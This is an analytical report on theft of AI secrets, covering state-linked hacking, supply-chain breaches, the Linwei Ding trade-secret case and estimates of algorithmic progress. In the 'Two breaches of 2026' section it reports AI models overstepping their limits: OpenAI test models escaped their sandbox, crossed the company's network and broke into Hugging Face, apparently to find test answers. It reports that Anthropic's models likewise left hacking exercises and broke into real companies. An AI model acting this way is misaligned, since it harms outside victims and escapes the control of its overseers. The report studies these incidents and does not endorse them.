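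Some employees were worried, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. His argument holds even if the hacker was a private individual, because a state service could presumably get in too. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024, saying he had leaked other information. He called the dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that his security concerns had not led to the dismissal, and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims.

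The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright when it published the story, and it disclosed this to readers. OpenAI had not confirmed the breach when ITPro wrote about it, but did not dispute it in the replies the Times printed.

### What someone could learn from the forum

The public does not know which discussions the hacker read, but the date suggests that some of them were valuable. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and kept its size, architecture and training method secret, and its engineers had presumably been writing to each other about all of these for months. A single message can reveal how many layers a model has. Another might name the setting that kept a large training run from going wrong, or mention that a promising idea failed at full size, which would let a rival skip the experiment.

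Employees' messages would give an outsider an incomplete and sometimes inaccurate picture, because colleagues write in shorthand, refer to code the outsider can't see, and are sometimes mistaken. A rival laboratory would have to test each hint before risking a training run on it, and a private hacker could do little with the details except sell them.

Staff discussions also contain information about people, such as who works on what and who can approve access. An intelligence service could use this to choose whom to approach or whose account to attack next. To a service planning years ahead, this information might be more useful than the technical details, many of which would be out of date in a year or two.

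Limits on outgoing data might prevent the theft of a model's weights, but they would hardly protect internal messages. If 500 employees each write 50 messages a day, at 200 bytes per message, they produce 1.25 gigabytes in 250 working days. A ten-megabit-per-second connection would need about nine days to send a one-terabyte model, but could send that year of messages in about 17 minutes.

People disagreed about how much such a theft mattered. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in June 2024 that it would probably not be hugely harmful if somebody else owned her company's latest technology. Her answer was about the models of that time and is a poor guide to the harm a theft could do now, because by 2026 models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

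### Attacks that investigators link to states

The clearest attempt on a frontier company is a phishing campaign from May 2024. A group that researchers call SweetSpecter emailed the work and private addresses of a few OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with error messages, and attached a file that would have given the group control of the recipient's computer. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) reports that the company's filters stopped the emails from reaching the work accounts. OpenAI says the whole campaign failed, but gives less detail about the private addresses, which company filters do not normally cover.

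OpenAI attributed the emails to a "suspected China-based adversary", relying on an assessment by a source it called credible but did not name. It also found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the campaign. The users of those accounts had asked about software flaws and about topics that would interest government employees.

The security company Proofpoint published more of the technical evidence in its *Security Brief*. It reported that the malware was a customised version of an old tool typically used by Chinese-speaking hackers, and that earlier campaigns by the same group contained traces of Chinese. The emails went to fewer than ten people, all directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint thought the group was probably after unpublished information about generative AI, but could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.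 The evidence that the hackers were Chinese speakers interested in AI is much stronger than the evidence that the Chinese government ordered the campaign.

Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on American plans to limit China's access to generative AI. Proofpoint's list of files shows that the malicious attachment was already circulating that day, so the article is very unlikely to have prompted the campaign, although the planned policy might have.

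Anthropic announced in November 2025 that a group had manipulated its programming tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into about 30 organisations worldwide. Fortune (2025) reports that the targets included large technology companies, and that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. Beijing denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune. Anthropic could follow the operation because the attackers were customers who ran it through Claude Code. The case shows that state hackers value a frontier model as a tool, but no theft of AI secrets has come to light from it.

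Google's analysts uncovered a much longer operation in late 2025. A group they call UNC6508 had been spying on academic, medical and military research institutions in the United States and Canada since September 2023. A Reuters report in The Star, *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026), lists artificial intelligence among the subjects the group sought, along with military strategy, unmanned vehicles and medical research. CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected* calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored. Google found the same custom-made backdoor at several victims and closed a Gmail account the group had used to move stolen data. This evidence links the intrusions to one another more strongly than it links them to Beijing. Google did not name the victims or describe any of them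 as an AI company, and nobody has reported a loss of AI research.

A Russian-linked group did steal AI-related technology, but from the drone industry. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who attacked more than 20 organisations, mainly ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, learning the product's architecture, its parts and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. Anthropic had a record of this work because the hackers used Claude for it. It based its attribution on a Russian-speaking operator, the choice of targets, and public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. Anthropic did not mention a frontier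 laboratory among the targets.

Google both builds frontier models and tracks state hackers, so it comes closest to offering an overall count. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in 2025 its analysts saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state groups they follow, but did see companies and researchers around the world trying to copy models through their APIs. Google suggests that thieves often no longer need to break into a company that sells access to its model.

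That explanation is incomplete, because a customer gets answers but not the weights, the architecture or the list of failed experiments. The phrase "direct attacks on frontier models" may also exclude an attack that starts with an email to an engineer. Google can only report on the groups it knows about, and UNC6508 had been active for two years before Google's analysts found it.

States could also buy what criminals steal. In March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used free software package, and used it to reach Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

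Reports disagree about what the thieves took. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says that the attack exposed the training methods behind leading models. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports only that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have more than four terabytes of data, that Mercor had not validated the claim, and that OpenAI was still checking whether its training data was involved. The thieves put the data up for auction, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, and one person familiar with the matter said that Mercor had paid a ransom. Google linked another large attack from the same wave to North Korea, but criminals claimed responsibility for the Mercor breach. An intelligence service could have bid for the data through a middleman without hacking anyone.

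Google has warned that such attacks on shared software are likely to remain a problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that programmers' rapid adoption of AI tools contributed to several large supply-chain compromises in 2025 and early 2026. Engineers at AI companies depend on the same kinds of software.

### Two breaches of 2026 as tests of defences

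In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it had deliberately reduced the safeguards on the models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts how they escaped their isolated environment, moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access, and then broke into Hugging Face. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and no government was involved.

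Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the company's public models. Unlike OpenAI in 2023, Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public within days. On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders.

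It is worrying that the models crossed OpenAI's research network and that the victim raised the alarm days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. A dishonest employee or a spy who started from the same place might have got as far. Because the models started inside the network, the case provides little evidence about how hard it is to get in. It also doesn't directly measure the controls around the weights.

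OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own test records. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had also left a hacking exercise and broken into real companies, which Anthropic had not noticed at the time. According to PBS, two of the three victims told Anthropic that they hadn't noticed either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

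These cases are unusually informative because the attacker's side kept records, whereas a victim normally can't count the intrusions it missed. Of the four organisations that the two companies' models broke into in these incidents, one noticed, two did not, and the fourth had not answered. Such a tiny sample is weak evidence about frontier laboratories in particular. But a trained spy would probably take more trouble to stay hidden than a model doing an exercise, so victims could well notice a smaller share of spies.

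The second case is Fireworks, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions in October 2026. On 6 October, the company discovered that a well-known criminal group had taken billing information and credentials. On 24 October, criminals got in again through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and reached datasets and other AI data. Fireworks sees both breaches as part of a wave in which criminals hijack companies' paid access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators found victims with up to $1 million in fraudulent charges, so profit could explain these attacks without state involvement.

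The second intrusion is better evidence about defences than the first. It came through a supplier less than three weeks after Fireworks had discovered the first, when the company was presumably on alert. Fireworks does not train frontier models and may have weaker defences than the companies that do, but those companies also rent machines from cloud providers. RAND grades criminal syndicates below even the ordinary operations of a leading state service, so a route that works for criminals should also work for a state.

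### Few thefts, or few that anyone reports

The public record contains no confirmed state theft from a frontier company. States may rarely have succeeded, or victims may have failed to notice thefts or kept quiet about them.

AI companies can usually keep a breach secret legally, because American breach laws mainly protect people whose personal data a company loses. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), for example, covers the personal information of the company's experts and offers them credit monitoring. A developer that loses only a training method generally does not have to notify anyone unless a contract requires it.

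California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, does not require developers to report every theft of model weights. KQED explains that the largest developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but to the governor's emergency office rather than the public. The duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, so a developer whose weights were stolen by a foreign intelligence service would have nothing to report until the theft led to such harm. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers a similarly short list of incidents. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the list includes ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, and a model that sabotages an instruction to shut down. It does not include theft, though a theft that caused large enough losses might count as damage.

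A rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 also requires companies listed on a stock exchange to report cyberattacks that they themselves judge material to investors. OpenAI was not listed in 2023.

There is also good evidence that victims overlook intrusions. UNC6508 stayed in one medical research university's systems for 26 months. The contractors whose domains the Justice Department seized had operated for eight years, since May 2018. Lee adds that Chinese state-affiliated groups increasingly use DeepSeek and other open models for hacking. Anthropic learned about the Russian drone theft because the thieves used Claude, but hackers who run an open model on their own machines leave no such record with an American company.

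Google, however, saw no direct attacks in 2025. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation but not of breaking in, eSecurity Planet reported. That would have been an obvious time to disclose any hacking the agencies knew about, but they might have kept it secret to protect their sources, or because the hackers worked for the state and not for the companies.

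A simple model shows how much the lack of cases can tell us. Suppose that states have stolen secrets from frontier companies *n* times. The victim notices each theft with probability *d*, and a theft that the victim notices becomes public with probability *p*. Then the chance that no case at all becomes public is

(1 − *dp*)^*n*.

| Thefts that really happened (*n*) | No public case if *dp* is 50% | If *dp* is 15% | If *dp* is 5% |
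|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| 5 | 3% | 44% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20% | 60% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 4% | 36% |

Nobody knows the real values. If victims notice half of all thefts and 30% of those become public, *dp* is 15%, and the lack of public cases makes twenty thefts unlikely but is compatible with five. The formula also assumes that the thefts are independent. If one company with poor monitoring or a habit of secrecy suffered several of them, the lack of public cases would be even weaker evidence that thefts are rare.

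Better evidence could distinguish between the explanations. If developers had to report every theft of weights or unpublished methods to the government in confidence, and the government published the yearly total, the public would learn how many thefts companies had kept quiet about. The total would still omit thefts that nobody noticed. To estimate those, a company can hire testers to steal something and record how often its staff catch them. Outside investigators can search old logs, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face incident. A company can also plant realistic but false design documents and check whether the false details appear elsewhere. If several frontier companies did all this and found nothing, it would be much more plausible that states have rarely succeeded.

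The evidence will also become clearer with time. Google took about two years to discover UNC6508, and the Justice Department took eight to act against the contractors. The lack of known cases from 2023 is therefore already some evidence that there were few, but it is too early to infer much from the lack of cases from 2026.

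## The insider case: Linwei Ding and Google's AI supercomputers

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets without hacking. Between May 2022 and April 2023, while looking for work in China, he copied more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account. In January 2026 an American jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage. The judge later overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to help the Chinese government when he copied the files.

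### The copying and the two companies

Ding, a Chinese national, had worked for two American chip-design companies before Google hired him in 2019. He wrote software that helped graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the hardware and the software.

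From 2020 he was also in touch with a recruiter in China. The Wire China, a magazine that covered the trial at length, reports that the recruiter introduced him to six companies without much success. In May 2022, Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On 21 May he uploaded the first 129 files, and in June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month.

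Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded them to his own Google Drive. By early May 2023 he had moved more than 1,200 documents, about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors later identified 105 of the documents, totaling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets, which is why reports of the case give different totals.

In August 2022 Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal library and whether any confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that the rules covered the documents, but that "knowledge is not" covered once a person has left the job. American law makes roughly the same distinction, and Ding was already on the wrong side of it because he had taken several hundred documents.

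Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October 2022, meeting investors on Rongshu's behalf. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, he and Yuan planned to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer for training language models. Several well-known investment firms turned them down. Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023. A month later he applied to MiraclePlus, a start-up programme in Beijing, with his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and supplied an email address he had set up himself. MiraclePlus accepted him and took 7% of Zhisuan in return for its investment.

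That autumn he looked for partners and customers, and several of those he found belonged to the Chinese state. He discussed an investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and visited a government-backed industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a university research institute in Sichuan. On 24 November 2023, at the MiraclePlus investor conference, he showed a slide in which he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform for clusters of tens of thousands of chips, and to adapt it to Chinese conditions. Soon afterwards he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai that supports people who bring expertise from abroad. In his application he promised to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

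Google still employed Ding and knew nothing of either company. Its security staff first noticed him in early December, after he had uploaded 66 more files from China to a second personal account. When an investigator called on 8 December, Ding said he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Later that month, Ding downloaded the older files to his personal computer.

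Ding resigned on 26 December, with a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Within three days, someone outside Google told the company about his presentation. Google cut off his access, searched his upload history and found his other uploads. FBI agents searched his home the day before the flight and arrested him in March 2024.

### What the documents would let a rival build

The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip: its internal specifications, the machines and systems built from it, and the software that runs them. Two cover the corresponding machines and software for GPUs, which Google buys from another company. The last two cover Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves data between machines in place of the main processor.

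The list consists of specifications and design documents. It contains no model weights or training data, and it doesn't mention source code or the finished layouts that a factory uses to make chips.

Such documents are valuable because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and if one is slow or fails, the others may have to wait. If better networking and scheduling raised a hypothetical 10,000-chip cluster from 30% to 40% of its theoretical speed, the owner would gain as much as from buying 3,333 more chips. Many Chinese companies are short of advanced chips and would welcome such a gain.

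The GPU and networking documents were probably the most useful to Ding, because he and Yuan had wanted to build with Nvidia chips. The TPU material might have helped a Chinese chip designer avoid mistakes, but the designer would still have needed years to complete a chip, find a factory able to make it and write the software.

At the trial, the two sides disagreed about how much anyone could do with the files. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it "very implausible" that someone could use the 105 documents to replicate the system or even parts of it. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's own promises to investors. Those promises are much better evidence of what he wanted investors to believe than of what he could build. One of his presentations described him as leading the design of Google's accelerator systems, although he was a mid-level engineer.

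Other people's reactions support the sceptical view. One investor turned Rongshu down because the plan lacked technical detail. A company that had interviewed Ding earlier worried that Google engineers might not adapt well elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure. The documents would probably have saved a capable team some months of design work and several failed experiments, but they would not have given it a working supercomputer. No public evidence shows that Zhisuan ever built one.

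### The two offences

Prosecutors charged each of the seven categories twice, once as theft of trade secrets under section 1832 of title 18 of the U.S. Code and once as economic espionage under section 1831. For both offences, they had to prove that the material was a trade secret and that Ding knowingly took it without permission. The offences differ in the intent required.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
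|---|---|---|
| Who was to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or an instrumentality or agent of one |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind, including strategic or reputational |
| State of mind | Intended that benefit, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed | Intended or knew that the theft would benefit the foreign state |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign trade | None required |
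| Maximum per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Ding tried to have the espionage charges dismissed before trial, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing to anyone. Judge Vince Chhabria held that section 1831 requires neither government sponsorship nor disclosure, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025).

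Chhabria was stricter about who has to benefit. In his view, it is not enough to intend to help China as a country or to profit from opportunities its government offers. He let the charges go ahead because an internal Zhisuan memo described plans to sell services to government bodies. He was more doubtful about the theory that Ding must have meant to help the state because he knew about its AI policies and wanted to advance them.

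### The verdict and the acquittal

The trial lasted eleven days. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding had stolen Google's technology to enrich himself and make his company successful, and had then offered it to organisations that the Chinese government controls. They said it was no crime to leave Google, start a company in China or want China to succeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* mentions two of the government-controlled organisations. Ding allegedly meant to help develop an AI supercomputer for them and to work on custom chips.

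The defence argued that Ding had kept notes for his own career and that the material was less secret and less valuable than Google claimed. His lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone. But a person can steal a trade secret without passing it on, so Fondo's argument was stronger against the espionage charges than against the theft charges.

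On 29 January 2026, after less than three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". This second claim went further than the charge, which did not require Ding to have acted for anyone. None of the evidence reported from the trial shows a Chinese official asking for the files.

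The espionage verdict had a weakness that becomes obvious when the events are put in order.

| Period | What Ding did with the secrets | His known dealings with Chinese state bodies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded them to his own account | None reported; he was dealing with Rongshu and investment firms |
| September to November 2023 | No new copying reported | Talks with state-owned companies, a university and local officials |
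| December 2023 | Downloaded the same files to his own computer | Application to the Shanghai talent programme; memo about government customers |

In hearings in May and June, Chhabria pressed prosecutors on the gap between the first row and the other two. In May he said it was "too great a leap" to infer from meetings in November that Ding had meant to benefit the same bodies in the spring. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reports the prosecutors' answer that a rational juror could conclude Ding had long planned what he later did. In June they said Ding might have conceived the plan as early as May 2022.

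Prosecutors also relied on the December download, which did coincide with Ding's approaches to the state, and described it as another instance of the same crime. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen the information and did not steal it again by moving it to a different device. He added that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports. Ding's lawyer said that a few sentences at trial could have fixed this.

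On 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. In the same ruling he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

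The judge's reading seems better supported than the government's. When Ding made his first uploads, he was talking to a private start-up about a job. The supercomputer plan came only after ChatGPT appeared, half a year later, and the known evidence of his thinking in 2022 concerns his career. The government's inference is not absurd, since people do form plans before they act on them, and twelve jurors found it convincing.

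The indictment may have made the prosecutors' job unnecessarily hard. Every espionage count covered a period ending on 17 April 2023, but the statute also covers knowingly possessing stolen trade secrets, and Ding still had the files when he later courted state-owned companies. A possession charge could have covered the months for which there was evidence of a link to the state, although a court might have rejected such a charge against the thief himself, for much the same reason that Chhabria gave about the download.

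Prosecutors usually prove such a link with communications, payments or a documented relationship, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes. They had that kind of evidence against Walter Liew, who sold companies in the state-owned Pangang group a secret process for making white pigment and was sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2014. But the Justice Department dropped its case against Pangang itself in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

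Some critics suspect that prosecutors bring espionage charges too readily when a defendant is Chinese. Under the China Initiative, an earlier Justice Department programme that the Biden administration ended in 2022, prosecutors brought a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin. At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He allowed the case to go ahead, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

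### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to the summary of their filing in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports disagree about the fine. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives it as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

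Ding's sentence is short compared with the maximum of ten years per count, but close to the one Anthony Levandowski received in 2020. Levandowski, who took trade secrets from Google's self-driving car project and later worked for Uber, was sentenced to 18 months and ordered to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. No foreign government was involved in that case, but with the espionage counts against Ding gone, the court was sentencing him for the same kind of crime, trade secret theft.

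Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions restored, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. No decision on either appeal was known in early December 2026. In the government's appeal, the judges decide afresh whether a reasonable jury could have convicted, and they must read the evidence in the way that best supports the verdict. This is more favorable to prosecutors than The Next Web suggests when it calls the standard demanding because Chhabria found that no reasonable jury could have convicted. If the appeal judges disagree with Chhabria, they can restore the convictions without a new trial.

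In the meantime, on 19 October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023. The Act applies to foreigners who engage in, benefit from or support significant theft of American trade secrets, and it requires neither a criminal conviction nor a link to a foreign government. The State Department first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, as King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) explains.

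The five entities are Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two funds that MiraclePlus manages, and a partnership that one of the funds owns. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that Zhisuan was sanctioned for knowingly engaging in or benefiting from the theft, MiraclePlus for supporting it financially, and the other three for their connection to MiraclePlus through ownership or control. Rongshu, the company that first offered Ding a job, is not on the list. The State Department described the theft as being for the benefit of Ding and Chinese technology companies, which fits the court's findings, but did not repeat the claim about China's government.

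EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that the finding against MiraclePlus does not mean it took or even saw Google's documents. The trial record suggests that Ding deceived MiraclePlus too, at least about his reference. Yet the sanctions probably hurt MiraclePlus most, because its whole business is raising and investing money, and Americans are now barred from buying significant amounts of its shares or debt.

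The full extent of the measures is less clear. EconoTimes reports that the entities' assets under American jurisdiction are frozen. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) notes that the Treasury put the entities on its "menu-based" list, which it normally uses for measures short of a full freeze. A licence gives businesses until 19 January 2027 to wind up their dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates, but it does not cover Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious, promised unspecified countermeasures and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

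### Which controls would have caught him

Google had many of the usual protections. It logged file transfers, restricted sensitive documents to staff whose work required them, and had a system to limit network access for employees travelling in China. For the theft convictions, these measures only had to be reasonable, even if they failed to prevent the theft. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Google's handling of insider threats had been "horrific".

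Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained at the trial why its software had missed the uploads. The program that watches outgoing files looks for clues such as an author's Google identifier or the internal folder a document came from. Copying the text into a notes app removed those clues. Volume was another difficulty, because the program records six million events a day, and false alarms on just 0.1% of them would give investigators 6,000 alerts to check daily.

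Counting the files each person uploaded would have helped with both problems. Few employees would have a good reason to send 129 PDFs to a personal account in one day, whatever the files contain. Google could also have compared file names with a list of secret projects, since many of Ding's file names included the internal code names of its AI chips. Blocking all uploads from work laptops to personal storage would have been the bluntest measure, and would have inconvenienced employees. Limiting the volume of outgoing data would have done little because the files were so small.

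On 8 December 2023, Google missed its easiest chance to catch Ding. It already had the logs that revealed his earlier uploads, but its investigator relied on his signed statement and closed the case. Three weeks later, after the tip, the company searched those logs and found all the uploads. Had it searched them on 8 December, it could have acted before Ding downloaded the secrets to his own computer.

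Ding also lied about where he was. While he was in China that December, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the office at his request, and Google didn't notice that his laptop was on another continent. Comparing his badge records with the laptop's location would have exposed the lie, and the company has an automatic alert for this mismatch. But the alert would have shown only where he was, not what he had copied, most of it more than a year earlier.

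All of these controls monitor files. In August 2022, Yuan asked for a talk to his engineers at their Thursday meeting, and no upload filter would have detected that.

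## Architecture and training methods: how know-how leaves a laboratory

Some of the most valuable methods in AI are short enough to explain in a talk like the one Yuan Ye wanted from Linwei Ding. A laboratory can also lose them through its own product, when staff change jobs, or when a rival hears that an approach works and works out the method itself. Know-how is therefore harder to guard than weights, and its theft is harder to prove.

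### What a lead in methods is worth

If the compute needed for a given performance halves every *h* months, a laboratory whose methods are *m* months out of date needs

2^(*m*/*h*)

times as much compute as the leader to build an equally good model. At the eight-month halving that RAND reports, a rival 16 months behind is two halvings behind, so it needs four times the compute. Where the leader trains on 10,000 chips, the rival needs 40,000 for the same number of weeks, and a theft that closed the whole gap would be worth 30,000 chips to it.

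The eight-month figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, so the rival's handicap could be anywhere from 2.2 to 9.2 times. Later estimates differ even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its estimate of a 60-fold annual gain on the models that reached each score on an index of benchmarks with the least training compute. The lowest estimate is from a forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which argues that the core learning algorithm has improved by only about 30% a year since 2018.

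| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute a rival 16 months behind would need |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post, core algorithm only | 1.3 times | 1.4 times the leader's |
| Epoch AI's study of 231 models | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| Epoch AI's later best guess | 10 times | 22 times |
| MIRI | 60 times | 235 times |

Much of this disagreement is about what to count. The high figures include better training data and, in some cases, distilled models. Epoch AI mentions an early distilled model, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the training compute. A follower can make such savings without learning any secret method. But some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

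The forum post tests its low figure on nanochat, a small public project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 for $73 of computing. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, some 600 times as much. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better algorithms, 2.5 to software tuning and 8 to better data. Its author admits having no experience training language models, and the four factors are guesses, though they multiply to the right total. They still show how the kind of insight a spy might steal can account for only a modest share of a huge fall in cost.

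Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the ideas that made language models more efficient. Epoch AI's method implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team removed one improvement at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

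They then trained a series of larger models and found that, unlike in the small one, the choice of architecture made a large difference. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, beat its predecessor, the LSTM, by a margin that grew with compute, from 7.9 times at an easy performance target to 29 times at a harder one. When they extended these curves to the size of 2023 models, they could account for an improvement of 3,360 times. The move from the LSTM to the transformer contributed a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from Chinchilla scaling, a correction under which developers enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed a factor of about 2.6.

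The experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI points out that the result depends on extrapolating the curves over five orders of magnitude. If the result is even roughly right, nobody had to steal the two most valuable ideas of the decade, because Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind's published the Chinchilla correction in 2022. If either company had kept its idea secret, a spy could have passed it on in a sentence or two.

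The finding also weakens the case that stolen methods can make up for missing chips, because an improvement that grows with scale most helps those who already have the most compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. A government short of chips would have to look for methods that work at its own scale, and might find that American methods for building giant models do little for small ones.

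Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used the MMLU-Pro benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Shared progress over the period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute of the top models grew about 5,000-fold. The developer mattered much more among weaker models. By the paper's estimate, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek, which RAND presents as an example of gains from clever algorithms, got 2.3 times as much.

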